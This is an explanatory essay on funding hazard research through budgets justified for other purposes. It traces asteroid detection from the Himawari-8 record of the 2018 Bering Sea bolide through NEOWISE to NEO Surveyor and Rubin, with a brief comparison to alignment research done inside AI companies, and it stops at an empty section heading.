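# Piggybacking Hazard Research on Budgets Justified by Other Purposes

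## What piggybacking is and why budgets are shared

In research funding, piggybacking means doing research for one purpose with money, instruments or staff whose budget was justified by another. Scientists who study asteroid impacts, epidemics, climate change and the risks of artificial intelligence all depend on it to some degree, and they disagree about whether they should.

A weather satellite's record of an asteroid explosion over the Bering Sea on December 18, 2018 is a small, well-documented example of piggybacking. The asteroid broke up in daytime, above cloud and about 26 kilometres above the water, hundreds of kilometres from the thinly populated coast of Kamchatka. Nobody on the ground or in a passing aircraft reported seeing it. The Japan Meteorological Agency's Himawari-8 satellite carries a camera that was funded to observe weather, not to watch for asteroids, and that scans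 the whole visible face of the Earth every ten minutes. Nearly two minutes after the explosion, the camera recorded a reddish column of dust and its long shadow on the clouds.

Nobody was looking at its pictures for asteroids either. American military sensors had detected the flash, but the public learned of it only in March 2019, and Simon Proud, a meteorologist at Oxford University, searched the Himawari archive after reading news of it. Borovička, Setvák and colleagues (2020), in *Satellite observation of the dust trail of a major bolide event*, then used the Japanese pictures and those of two American satellites to reconstruct the asteroid's path. (A bolide is a very bright meteor.) Their direction of arrival differed by about 13 degrees, give or take 9, from the one in the US government's data. The dust did not reveal the asteroid's speed, so they used the military figure. The energy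 remains in dispute. The US data gave 173 kilotons of TNT, more than ten times the Hiroshima bomb, but other researchers estimated 50 kilotons from infrasound, the very low-pitched sound that large explosions send through the air. At 50 kilotons the asteroid would have been only about six metres across.

According to Borovička and colleagues, no scientific system monitors the whole globe for such explosions. The military sensors detect them as a byproduct, as do the infrasound stations that monitor for violations of the nuclear test ban. Without the military sensors, the event would have gone unnoticed, even though data from several civilian satellites contained traces of it.

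### Terms

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Definition* of a hazard covers any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, property damage, economic disruption or environmental harm. It includes natural and technological dangers but excludes armed conflict. Hazard research here means research meant to detect, understand or prevent a possible large-scale harm. Unlike the UN definition, this excludes small accidents and includes defence against deliberate attacks with germs.

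The host budget is a budget that was justified on other grounds but also pays for the added research. For the Bering Sea pictures, it was Japan's weather forecasting budget. The marginal cost is the extra cost of adding one activity to something already funded. In that case, it was little more than the cost of the researchers' time.

A dedicated mission is designed and funded for the hazard alone. The National Academies' *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes* (2019), a study by an expert committee that advised the US space agency NASA, begins with the Bering Sea explosion and recommends a dedicated space telescope to find near-Earth objects (NEOs), the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. The committee also found that Congress had ordered NASA to survey these objects without giving it specific funding to do so properly. Unfunded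 orders like this are a common reason for piggybacking, since the agency must find the money or instruments elsewhere.

### Three ways of sharing a budget

The cheapest way to piggyback is to reuse an existing instrument. NASA did this when it used its WISE infrared telescope to search for asteroids under the name NEOWISE. Researchers have also written software that finds fireballs in data from the lightning detectors on two American weather satellites. But a reused instrument's design is already fixed. The lightning detectors record only a narrow band of light and give no trajectories. They also cover only the Americas and the neighbouring oceans, so the Bering Sea explosion was outside their view.

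Scientists can also add an instrument of their own to a shared platform. Space engineers use the term "hosted payload" for an instrument that draws its power, communications or other services from a satellite with a different primary mission. The hazard researchers design the sensor, but it must meet the host's requirements. The most important rule in NASA's *Hosted Payload Interface Guide for Proposers* (2018) is "do no harm": the instrument must not damage the host satellite or degrade its performance. The satellite's operator may refuse to launch the instrument even after the two have been tested together, and may cut its power in orbit if the satellite's own services degrade. Carey (2012), an engineer on the same NASA project, wrote in *CII Environmental Guidelines* that a hosted instrument should protect the rest of the satellite at the expense of its own safety.

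Piggybacking also restricts design, because engineers often begin work on an instrument before they know which satellite will carry it. NASA advises them to design for the tightest limits among the likely hosts, so the sensor may end up smaller or use less power than its eventual satellite would have allowed.

In the remaining arrangement, one budget line pays for dual-purpose research, which serves both a hazard goal and an ordinary scientific, health or commercial one. An immunologist who studies how the body recognises a virus may be helping to prepare for both a germ attack and next winter's influenza with the same experiment. An accountant can state the marginal cost of a hosted sensor, but dual-purpose research has no separate hardware and so no separate bill. Somebody has to decide how much of the work counts towards the hazard, and the label may depend more on the funding than on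 the science.

Biodefense, the defence against biological attack, partly reverses this arrangement. When the United States raised its biodefense spending after the anthrax letters of 2001, the hazard justified the money and part of it went to general microbiology and immunology, so the hazard budget was the host. Such a budget may pay for work that does little for biodefense, or draw scientists towards a short list of feared germs, whereas the risk with a weather agency is that it neglects a climate sensor.

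### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented. A weather agency plans a satellite that costs 500. Climate scientists want to add a sensor to it, which would cost 40. A separate climate satellite with the same sensor would cost 200.

The two satellites would cost 700 if built separately. Putting the climate sensor on the weather satellite lowers the total to 540, because the sensor can use the weather satellite's rocket, power supply, radio link and ground station. The saving is proportionally larger for the climate scientists, who pay 40 instead of 200 and could put sensors on five weather satellites for the same 200.

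The price of 40 assumes that the weather agency pays every shared cost. If the two sides split the saving of 160 equally, the climate side would pay 120 and the weather side 420. Paying only the marginal cost saves money but brings little influence. NASA notes that commercial hosting fees are so small compared with the revenue an operator expects from its satellite that the government may have to give up some of the oversight and decision rights it would hold in a dedicated mission.

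Now the weather satellite overruns by 40. It alone costs 540, the whole sum the agency had approved for the satellite and sensor together. The managers can ask for more money, cut something the forecasters need, or remove the sensor. Removing the sensor brings the programme back within budget without making any forecast worse. The agency saves 40, but the climate scientists must find 200 if they still want the measurement. In 2006, American officials faced a similar choice over the climate sensors on a troubled weather satellite programme. If the climate scientists had flown their own satellite, an overrun on the weather satellite would not have threatened their sensor so directly. But a finance ministry could still have cancelled their satellite, and no weather forecasters would have defended it.

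Suppose the climate scientists spend their 200 on five hosted sensors and lose the money for any sensor its host drops. On average, they can expect more working sensors than the one a dedicated satellite would be certain to provide, as long as each hosted sensor has a better than one-in-five chance of reaching orbit. This calculation strongly favors sharing, but it assumes that the sensors are interchangeable and that the risk to each is independent. If the five host satellites share a design, a single decision may remove all their sensors. One gap can also badly damage a climate record, a series of measurements stable enough over decades to show slow change, because scientists then struggle to tell a change in the climate from a change of instrument.

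Real savings can be as large as the example suggests. *Military Space Systems* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined defence sensors on commercial satellites, where the government pays only part of the satellite, launch and ground costs. The Air Force's Hosted Payload Office estimated that hosting one experimental infrared sensor had saved nearly $300 million compared with using a dedicated satellite. That estimate comes from the office that arranges hosting, which based its savings analyses on only two real cases.

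Defence officials told GAO that they feared losing control of an instrument if the host company's needs changed, and that the company could in theory switch it off to free power for something else. Industry representatives responded that a contract can protect the instrument's priority. Timing is also an obstacle, because a new defence satellite system takes more than seven years on average to reach its first launch, while a commercial one takes two to three. The hosted project therefore usually has to speed up or miss the launch. The US Missile Defense Agency kept pace by adopting the host's schedule.

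### The four parts of independence

Sharing a budget affects a project's independence as well as its cost and survival, because whoever controls the host budget can shape the research. Independent researchers are free to choose their questions, use the models and data they need, publish unwelcome findings, and continue when the funder's interests change. Fireball research, though harmless, has faced limits on each of these freedoms.

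Piggybacking first limits the questions researchers can study, because the host's purpose determines what the instruments look for. The staff of the test-ban network do not routinely scan its recordings for asteroids, and researchers mostly use the recordings to check events they already know about from other sources. Researchers also have only partial access to the data. For the military detections, they get a public table with the time, place, velocity and energy of each listed event. Some entries are incomplete, some detected fireballs never appear, and Borovička and colleagues note that the velocities have proved unreliable wherever cameras on the ground could check them.

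Publication came almost three months after the Bering Sea explosion. The science writer Nola Taylor Redd, in Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, attributed the delay to official channels, the holidays and a government shutdown. A NASA manager guessed that the sensitive location had required extra confirmation. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, would not say which instruments had detected the fireball, because some of the data came from highly sensitive intelligence systems. Nobody involved had a motive to bury the result, so this was a much easier test of piggybacking than a finding that would embarrass the funder or cost it money.

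Infrasound's longer history shows how piggybacked research can lapse and resume with its host programme. *The utility of infrasound in global monitoring of extraterrestrial impacts* (2024) recounts that earlier infrasound surveillance detected ten large bolides before it dwindled in the mid-1970s, along with the research that depended on it. Both revived after the test-ban treaty opened for signature in the 1990s, for reasons unrelated to asteroids. When scientists analysed the old recordings decades later, they found signs that the risk of impacts was higher than people had assumed. Other evidence supported this finding after an asteroid injured about 1,600 people around the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013.

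A researcher may have some of these freedoms and not others. An employee can have excellent access but no say over what the employer publishes. Outsiders are free to publish anything, but they have very little access.

### Alignment research and the dispute over sharing

The same questions arise in artificial intelligence, where companies that sell AI systems also employ people to study their dangers. Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. The two overlap. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully improves both its alignment and its value as a product.

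*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) observes that companies and nations often compete over capabilities, while research on managing AI's risks is often in their mutual interest, at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property. It adds that doubts about reliability and security hold back the adoption of AI agents, systems that act with some autonomy, so progress on safety there also helps business. Alignment research can therefore be dual-purpose, but a company has a stronger commercial reason to fund the part that improves its products than to fund work on dangers that no customer has met yet.

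People who favour sharing point to the low marginal cost of adding hazard research to a project that is already funded. Money for remote dangers is scarce, and a sensor on somebody else's satellite, or a safety team inside a company that already owns the computers, may produce results years before a separate budget exists. They would rather have an imperfect measurement now than wait for a perfect one that nobody funds.

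Those who want separate budgets answer that the hazard will come second whenever the two purposes conflict, whether in designing an instrument or in cutting a budget. The National Academies committee took this side for asteroids, recommending that missions with important planetary defence goals should not have to compete against missions with important scientific goals.

Other critics worry that a hazard can draw money and talent away from questions that researchers themselves consider more important. Some microbiologists made this complaint about the growth of biodefense.

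## The case for sharing budgets, and the second use of the WISE telescope

In fiscal year 2009, NASA's programme for finding near-Earth objects had a budget of about $4 million, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). In December 2009, NASA's astrophysics division launched the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a telescope for mapping stars and galaxies, on a mission that cost $320 million, according to SpaceNews. At its 2009 level, the asteroid programme's entire budget would have taken 80 years to cover that cost. Instead, the programme paid for software to find asteroids in the images WISE was already taking for astronomers.

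The second use of WISE is the strongest case for piggybacking because it saved the programme years as well as money. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. WISE was measuring asteroids by January 2010. NEO Surveyor, the first infrared space telescope that NASA has designed to find such objects, will launch in 2027 at the earliest, according to *NASA Mission Concludes After Years of Successful Asteroid Detections* (2024), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages both telescopes for NASA. Critics of borrowed instruments need to explain what the programme should have done in the 17 years between.

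The asteroid programme already routinely borrowed equipment. It paid for about 11 percent of the observing time on the Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii. For radar, it used an antenna at Goldstone in California that exists mainly to communicate with spacecraft and is available to astronomers only a few percent of the time.

The argument depends, however, on the borrowed instrument suiting the new purpose and on someone continuing to pay for it after the host program has finished with it. WISE was well suited to observing asteroids, but its host program finished with it after ten months.

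### Why a telescope for galaxies can measure asteroids

WISE's main goals were to find the most luminous galaxies in the universe and the closest, coolest stars. Studying asteroids and comets was a secondary goal. The same detectors work for all of these because sunlight warms asteroids, which then give off heat as infrared light.

Visible light is a poor guide to an asteroid's size. A small pale rock and a large dark one can look equally bright, because brightness is proportional to *pD*², where *D* is the diameter and *p* is the albedo, a measure of how reflective the surface is. *Preliminary Results from NEOWISE* (Mainzer, Bauer and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from the middle of the range that WISE observed. At the same visible brightness, an asteroid would be about 470 metres across if its albedo were 0.5 and about 1,500 metres if it were 0.05. The larger body would have about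 30 times the volume, and so could do far more damage.

Infrared light removes most of this ambiguity. *Wide-Field Infrared Surveys* (Wright, 2015), a talk by the astronomer who led WISE, gives the share of all incoming sunlight that an asteroid reflects as about 0.4*p*. The pale asteroid therefore absorbs 80 percent of the sunlight that falls on it and the dark one 98 percent, and each radiates what it absorbs as heat. If the two are the same size, the pale one reflects ten times as much light, but the dark one radiates only about 22 percent more heat. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, and so its distances from the Earth and the Sun, they can calculate its diameter from the measured heat. Mainzer and colleagues expected to estimate the diameter of a 130-metre asteroid with a well-known orbit to within 10 percent.

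Infrared surveys also miss fewer dark asteroids than visible-light surveys do. WISE could discover asteroids on its own, whereas earlier infrared telescopes had observed almost exclusively asteroids that visible-light surveys had already found, so their samples contained too few dark ones.

### How the software found moving objects

WISE photographed nearly every part of the sky at least eight times, and its standard software combined the exposures to bring out faint stars and galaxies. The software suppressed anything that appeared in one exposure but not the next, because it looked like a fault, such as a cosmic ray striking the detector. Without changes, the software would have removed most asteroids too, because they move between exposures. NASA had also planned to publish only the combined images.

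The planetary-science money paid for a public archive of the single exposures and for a program to search them. The project was called NEOWISE, a name NASA later gave to the whole mission.

The search program ran about every four days, on lists of all the points of light in the latest three or four days of images. It first discarded known faults and very weak signals. Near the plane in which the planets orbit, WISE passed over the same patch of sky roughly every 90 minutes. The program next removed every point that had moved less than two arcseconds (1/1,800 of a degree) between passes, which eliminated the stars and galaxies. It then paired the remaining points, calculated the speed and direction each pair implied, and joined pairs that agreed into chains. A chain needed at least five sightings to count. A typical asteroid was sighted ten times over 36 hours.

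About 80 percent of the chains matched objects that astronomers already knew. Scientists checked the rest by eye and, within ten days of the sightings, sent the good ones to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, the international clearing house for such observations. The Center posted the likely near-Earth objects on a web page so that other astronomers, many of them amateurs, could look for them.

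This last step was essential because 36 hours of sightings do not fix an orbit well enough to find the asteroid again on its next visit. Ground telescopes had to pick it up within two to four weeks. About 15 of the first 135 discoveries got no follow-up because they were too faint or no suitable telescope was free. Wright names 2010 MU112 as the most hazardous object WISE discovered. It is 600 metres across and darker than coal, with an albedo of about 2 percent, and will pass about a million kilometres from the Earth in 2082. David Tholen, an astronomer in Hawaii, found it again in February 2013, well over two years after WISE discovered it.

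The telescope's scanning pattern, which its designers had chosen for mapping the sky, also set a speed limit. An asteroid that crossed the sky at more than about 3.2 degrees a day could leave the survey's path before WISE had seen it five times, and the asteroids passing closest to the Earth tend to move fastest. One of them, 2020 TK3, was moving at 70.5 degrees a day. The automatic search had no chance of catching it, and the team recovered two images of it by hand, as IPAC's *WISE Moving Object Pipeline Subsystem (WMOPS)* records. (IPAC is the data centre at Caltech that processed the images.)

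### The host stops paying

WISE carried frozen hydrogen to keep its own heat from swamping its detectors, and the hydrogen would last only until the autumn of 2010. Two of the four detectors would still work after that. Wright proposed spending $6.5 million to run those two for three more months and finish a second map of the sky.

In April 2010, NASA asked a panel of astronomers to rank eleven missions by the science they offered per dollar. The panel ranked the WISE extension last and recommended no money for it (NASA, *Report of the 2010 Senior Review of the Astrophysics Division Operating Missions*, 2010). The search for near-Earth objects did not help the case, because the panel assumed that it needed the two longer-wavelength detectors and would end when the coolant ran out.

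That assumption was wrong. The coolant ran out on September 30, and the planetary science division paid to keep the telescope going for another four months, until it had scanned all the way around the asteroid belt. Lakdawalla (2010), in *Great news for asteroid surveys from WISE and Arecibo*, called the news "a huge surprise". Those four months also completed the second map of the sky, so the asteroid budget paid for work that the astronomers' own panel had refused to fund. The astrophysics division later paid to combine the two maps in the AllWISE project.

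NASA put the telescope into hibernation in February 2011, and it stayed switched off in orbit for 32 months, although it could still detect asteroids. Its prospects improved in 2013, when an asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk in February and the Obama administration asked Congress to double the asteroid programme's budget. NASA also wanted targets for a plan to capture a small asteroid and send astronauts to it. Astronomy's *WISE reactivated to hunt for asteroids* (2013) gives this as part of the reason for the restart, so the telescope's second use also relied partly on a budget for something else.

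The survey resumed in December 2013, and *Initial Performance of the NEOWISE Reactivation Mission* (2014) reports that its data were as good as before the hibernation. The satellite had no engine to maintain its orbit, and NASA expected it to sink too low for useful work by about 2017, but the survey continued until NASA ended it on July 31, 2024. NASA turned off the transmitter on August 8, and the spacecraft burned up in the atmosphere that November.

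### Objects observed and objects discovered

NEOWISE counts of near-Earth objects vary widely, mostly because some include every object the telescope observed and others include only those it discovered.

| Survey period | Who paid for operations | Near-Earth objects observed | Of these, discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to August 2010, fully cooled | Astrophysics | 428 | 114 |
| All of January 2010 to February 2011 | Astrophysics, then planetary science | At least 584 | 135 |
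| December 2013 to July 2024 | Planetary science | 1,598 | 215, or 80 if that total includes the earlier 135 |

The split for the cooled months comes from *NEOMOD 3* (2024), and the totals to February 2011 come from Mainzer and colleagues. JPL's *NASA's WISE Mission Warms Up but Keeps Chugging Along* (2010) gives 120 discoveries by October 4, 2010, so the four-month extension added only about 15. The figure of 1,598 for the reactivated mission comes from *Cross validation of albedo determination for 1627 Ivar from three different techniques* (2025).

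JPL does not say whether the 215 discoveries it reports include those of 2010 and 2011. It also reports that the telescope detected more than 3,000 near-Earth objects, which is consistent with a later search of the archive. *Validation of the Survey Simulator tool for the NEO Surveyor mission* (2023) describes how researchers searched the old images again, checked candidates by eye and recovered thousands of sightings that the team had never reported. This brought the total to 3,330 objects, over a tenth of all those known.

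When NASA restarted the telescope, it expected to discover about 150 near-Earth objects and measure about 2,000 others in three years. After more than ten years, the mission had measured 1,598, or about 150 a year, compared with the nearly 670 a year implied by the forecast. It discovered at most 20 a year, against a forecast of 50. If total discoveries exceeded the forecast at all, it was only because the telescope operated for three times as long as planned. Ground telescopes were far better at discovery. The Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona found more than 600 near-Earth objects in 2013 alone.

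WISE's measurements of asteroid sizes were more useful than its discoveries. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (Mainzer, Grav and colleagues, 2011) used the 428 near-Earth asteroids detected while the telescope was cooled to estimate how many exist in all. WISE had detected known and unknown objects in the same way and with the same sensitivity throughout, which made it possible to correct for the ones it missed. The paper estimated that there were 981 ± 19 asteroids larger than a kilometre and about 20,500 ± 3,000 larger than 100 metres. The second figure was lower than earlier estimates. The first showed that astronomers had already found more than 90 percent of the kilometre-sized asteroids, a goal Congress had set in the 1990s. All of the observations came from months when the astrophysics division was paying to fly the telescope.

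### What the second life cost

Lindley Johnson, who ran the asteroid programme, estimated that the reactivated telescope would cost about $5 million a year to run, according to Physics World's *NASA's WISE telescope poised for second life as asteroid hunter*. Three years would come to $15 million, less than 5 percent of the original mission's cost. If the estimate held for the whole second survey, the total was about $53 million, or a sixth of the original cost.

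However, the asteroid programme's budget was $20 million, and the telescope, though cheap for a space telescope, would have taken a quarter of it. Johnson thought he might manage the restart on that budget, but said it would be much more feasible with $40 million. The programme got $40 million in fiscal year 2014, which cut the telescope's share to an eighth.

The $5 million is a forecast. An audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General lists an actual payment of $900,000 for NEOWISE data analysis in fiscal year 2013, which ended before the new survey began. That money paid for work on the old images, so it is a poor guide to the cost of operating a satellite. The same audit found that one executive at headquarters, with no staff, oversaw 64 grants and contracts, and that the programme's managers could not say what resources they needed. A programme that relies on other people's instruments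 can grow one opportunity at a time without anyone working out what the whole job requires.

### The dispute over the diameters

The sizes are the main product, so their accuracy matters. Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist by training and a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, challenged them in *An empirical examination of WISE/NEOWISE asteroid analysis and results* (2018). He argued that the team had understated its errors and that its fitted curves often missed the measurements they were meant to describe. He also alleged that some diameters the team presented as results of its heat model were copied from earlier measurements by radar and other methods. In *Response to "An empirical examination of WISE/NEOWISE asteroid analysis and results"* (2018), the team answered that several of these claims were wrong and that it could not reproduce the asteroid fits Myhrvold had published.

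The allegation of copying is the most serious one for the claim of 10 percent accuracy. Radar is one of the few independent checks on a diameter measured from infrared light, and the check is worthless if the supposed infrared figure was copied from the radar. The dispute matters less for judging the danger from an impact. Visible light alone leaves the diameter uncertain by a factor of three or more, so infrared measurements would still be a much better guide even if their errors were two or three times as large as the team said.

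Myhrvold had no role in the mission, but he could make his case because the data were public. *NEOWISE Reactivation Mission Year Three* (2017) notes that NASA released the calibrated images and detection lists every year. Others could also check the results using the archive of single exposures, which the asteroid programme had paid for to help its own search.

### MaxWISE and the return of the astronomers

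From 2013 the roles were reversed, with the asteroid budget paying for the telescope and astronomers who studied stars and galaxies wanting to piggyback on it. They needed the exposures added together, as in the original mission, because most of the objects they cared about were too faint to appear in a single exposure. But the planetary science division paid only for single exposures and lists of what was in them.

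Astronomers at JPL and elsewhere therefore proposed a project called MaxWISE to combine all the images from both surveys. Eisenhardt's *MaxWISE* describes what the project would have offered. Three more years of asteroid hunting would increase the number of complete sky maps from two to eight, and the time they spanned from six months to six years. Astronomers could then detect tens of thousands of cool nearby stars by their slow movement across the sky. They could also see typical galaxies as they were about 3 billion years after the Big Bang, whereas the existing maps showed them only as far back as 8 billion years after it.

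The first year of work would have cost $2.4 million. In a review published by NASA (2014), another panel of astronomers liked the idea because the data were "being taken anyway". The panel rejected a part of the plan that would have sent out alerts about sudden changes in the sky, but recommended funding the rest, roughly half of the request. NASA still refused. Its response, reprinted in *Shutdown for Spitzer and MaxWISE?* (Cowing, 2014), was that the money could come only from missions the panel had rated higher. Amy Mainzer, who led NEOWISE, told Universe Today that the decision was "tremendously disappointing". By Wright's count, this was the third proposal to fail. The first had gone to a funding competition that then lost its funding, and NASA itself had invited the second.

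A new purpose can thus shut out the old one, although the asteroid hunters had not obstructed anybody and Mainzer wanted the project to go ahead. The obstacle was that the two divisions had separate budgets. One had no reason to pay for galaxy research, and the other had to weigh even a small sum against missions that were wholly its own. A project with a low marginal cost is easier to justify, but it still needs a budget holder with money to spare.

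The exclusion was only partial. At a 2015 meeting, astronomers told the organisers that something like MaxWISE was needed to process the images and make the results available to everyone (*Results from the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) Future Uses Session*, 2015). Researchers then began to do part of the work themselves. *Full-depth Coadds of the WISE and First-year NEOWISE-Reactivation Images* (2016) presented the first full-sky maps to combine exposures from before and after the hibernation. By 2017, the archive held over 21 million single exposures at the two surviving wavelengths, about 140 terabytes, and researchers were adding them together to look for changes over time (*Time-resolved WISE/NEOWISE Coadds*, 2017).

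## The case for a dedicated mission, and how NEO Surveyor came to be funded

The asteroid programme inherited NEOWISE's orbit, detectors and scanned strip of sky, none of which would have been chosen for a search for dangerous asteroids. Advocates of separate funding expect this kind of mismatch whenever researchers borrow an instrument. They add that a science agency is unlikely to build the right instrument instead, because it ranks proposals by scientific value, and a complete search for hazards has relatively little. NASA spent more than a decade studying a telescope designed for asteroids before it agreed to build one. That history supports much of the advocates' case, although the telescope has had funding problems even since NASA approved it.

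### How the two telescopes differ

The astronomer Amy Mainzer has led both NEOWISE and its successor, NEO Surveyor. The table compares NEOWISE after its restart, as described in *Initial Performance of the NEOWISE Reactivation Mission*, with the plan for NEO Surveyor in *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023). Temperatures are in kelvin, measured from absolute zero, and a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre.

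| | NEOWISE from December 2013 | NEO Surveyor as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit | Low polar orbit around the Earth, slowly drifting | Around a point 1.5 million km from the Earth, towards the Sun |
| Cooling | Coolant used up, telescope at about 74 kelvin | No coolant needed, telescope below 57 kelvin |
| Wavelengths | 3.4 and 4.6 micrometres | 4 to 5.2 and 6 to 10 micrometres |
| Direction of view | About 92.5 degrees from the Sun | 45 to 120 degrees from the Sun |
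| Exposure | 7.7 seconds | About 145 seconds, from six exposures combined |
| Repeat pattern | About 12 sightings in a day and a half | Four sightings in 6 to 9 hours, repeated about 13 days later |

NEO Surveyor's clearest advantage is its view towards the Sun. Asteroids with orbits like the Earth's tend to pass close to the Earth, and they are easiest to find in the part of the sky near the Sun, where ground telescopes can look only briefly around dusk and dawn. NEOWISE had a short sunshade and a low orbit, so it could look no closer than about 90 degrees from the Sun. Even that view helped, since about 25 percent of the near-Earth objects it detected counted as potentially hazardous, compared with 8 percent of those that ground surveys discovered in 2013. NEO Surveyor's sunshade is about six metres tall and lets it look to within 45 degrees of the Sun. In the team's simulations, detections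 are densest at that 45-degree limit.

NEO Surveyor's orbit is so far from the Earth that shields and black-painted radiators can keep the telescope cold without frozen hydrogen, so there is no coolant to run out. The team hopes to operate it for 12 years. It also carries propellant to hold its orbit, which NEOWISE lacked. The National Academies cite an estimate that a small visible-light telescope would cost about $480 million in orbit near the Earth and about $120 million more at a point like NEO Surveyor's.

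Lower temperatures also let a telescope observe the wavelengths at which asteroids emit most of their heat. A near-Earth asteroid is usually at 200 to 300 kelvin, and at the warm end of that range its emission peaks at around 10 micrometres. After its coolant ran out, NEOWISE could detect only the short-wavelength edge of this emission. Its diameter estimates were then accurate to about 25 percent, compared with 10 percent when all four detectors worked. Overestimating an asteroid's diameter by 25 percent nearly doubles its calculated volume and therefore its impact energy, while overestimating it by 10 percent adds a third. NEO Surveyor's longer-wavelength channel is much closer to the peak. The shorter-wavelength channel helps to establish an asteroid's temperature and records background stars, which are used to determine where the telescope is pointing.

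Each exposure also covers about 19 times as much sky as one of NEOWISE's. The telescope collects light for longer at each position, so it can detect fainter asteroids, which are smaller or farther away.

The repeat pattern lets NEO Surveyor find its asteroids again by itself, whereas NEOWISE depended on ground telescopes. Four sightings within a few hours show an asteroid's direction and speed, and four more about 13 days later are usually enough to calculate its orbit. But according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly review of the agency's large projects, the team recently discovered that it may need three observations of an object instead of the planned two. If the third requires another return visit, some small asteroids may have moved out of range by then.

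NEO Surveyor must find two thirds of the asteroids larger than 140 metres whose orbits pass within about 7.5 million kilometres of the Earth's. Mainzer and colleagues expect the catalogue, including asteroids that other telescopes have already found, to contain 82 percent of them after five years and 90 percent after about ten. These estimates come from simulations by the mission's own team, and NEOWISE made fewer than half as many discoveries a year as its team had forecast.

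Without the new telescope, the search would be much slower. In 2023, astronomers knew of about 40 percent of an estimated 25,000 near-Earth asteroids of this size and were finding roughly 450 more a year. At that rate, reaching 90 percent would take another 28 years, or longer if the remaining ones are harder to find. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) reports NASA's own estimate of at least 30 years. The delay matters because deflecting an asteroid takes time. In 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres across and changed its velocity by 3 millimetres per second. A similar spacecraft would have to hit an asteroid of that size decades before the predicted impact to make it miss the Earth.

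### Why NEOCam lost as a science mission

NEO Surveyor began as a proposal called NEOCam, short for Near-Earth Object Camera. For more than ten years NASA paid to develop its technology without committing to build the spacecraft. Its main chance of full funding was the Discovery programme, a contest for relatively cheap missions to study the solar system.

Discovery's judges rely heavily on the decadal survey, a report in which planetary scientists set out their priorities for the next ten years. The survey published in 2011 explicitly left out "issues relating to the hazards posed by near Earth objects", so NEOCam's main purpose matched none of the survey's priorities. The NEOCam team could still point to what the telescope would reveal about the origins of asteroids and comets, but judged on its science, it was competing with missions designed for science alone.

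A scientist who wants to know how many near-Earth asteroids exist can measure a fair sample and estimate the total, as the WISE team did with 428 of them. Each further asteroid then adds less to the answer. Protecting the Earth requires finding each dangerous asteroid and working out its orbit, so a sample is of little use. The last 10 percent of a survey may add almost nothing to the science and still include an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. A panel that ranks missions by scientific return per dollar, like the one that put the WISE extension last in 2010, will tend to stop funding a survey long before it is complete.

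In 2019, the National Academies committee concluded that this amounted to a bias against planetary defence missions, in Discovery and in any other programme without an explicit planetary defence component. It therefore recommended that these missions not compete with science missions, and suggested a separate series of planetary defence missions as one way to do so. It also called for a dedicated infrared telescope if NASA was to meet the 90 percent goal within about ten years.

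The committee's reasoning about the rules is persuasive, but it does not establish that NEOCam would have won under fairer ones. NEOCam reached the final round, according to SpaceNews, so the judges evidently saw scientific merit in it, though it may have lost to a better science proposal.

### Rubin, a shared telescope on the ground

The committee also considered whether a telescope that astronomers were already building could do the job. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, then called the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, photographs the sky in visible light to study galaxies, exploding stars and much else. Unlike WISE, it was designed with asteroids among its goals. Specialists told the National Academies that it would find 50 to 60 percent of the target objects in ten years, or about 77 percent when combined with other searches.

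Even those figures are probably too optimistic. They count asteroids above a certain brightness, which corresponds to a diameter of 140 metres only if the surface has average darkness. NEOWISE found a large group of near-Earth asteroids with an albedo of around 0.03, and by the standard formula one of these would need to be about 305 metres across to count. Mainzer and colleagues therefore argue that surveys must detect asteroids 2.5 times fainter to find 90 percent of those above 140 metres.

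The committee found that even a version of Rubin optimised for asteroids would take several decades to reach the 90 percent goal, so Rubin's shortfall does not show that sharing was a mistake. Rubin works in visible light, only at night and through the atmosphere, and it would have the same limits if the asteroid programme controlled all of its time. Ground telescopes are also cheap for their size. A 2017 estimate put a dedicated eight-metre telescope on the ground at about a seventh of the cost of a half-metre one in space, though the ground telescope would have 250 times the light-collecting area.

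Rubin has found many asteroids so far, but few of them are near-Earth objects. The observatory issued its first alerts on February 24, 2026, and the Minor Planet Center listed two of the objects as possible near-Earth objects awaiting confirmation. In April, the University of Washington (2026), whose researchers wrote the detection software, announced more than 11,000 new asteroids from preliminary data, 33 of them near-Earth. By September 8, the total had reached at least 35,000, including 47 near-Earth objects, according to Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*. Existing surveys discover 2,500 to 3,000 near-Earth objects a year.

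Rubin had been fully operational for little more than two months by then, too short a time for its count to test a ten-year forecast. More than 99 percent of the new asteroids it has found are not near-Earth objects, but they are still useful to NEO Surveyor. In the plane where the planets orbit, NEO Surveyor's images will contain about a thousand asteroids from the belt between Mars and Jupiter for every near-Earth one, and software can wrongly link sightings of different asteroids. The software should make fewer of these mistakes as Rubin catalogues more of the belt. Rubin will also measure the sunlight an asteroid reflects, while NEO Surveyor measures its heat, and combining the two measurements gives the asteroid's albedo. Mainzer and colleagues, who have an obvious interest in the answer, think both telescopes are likely to be necessary.

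### Paying for a dedicated mission

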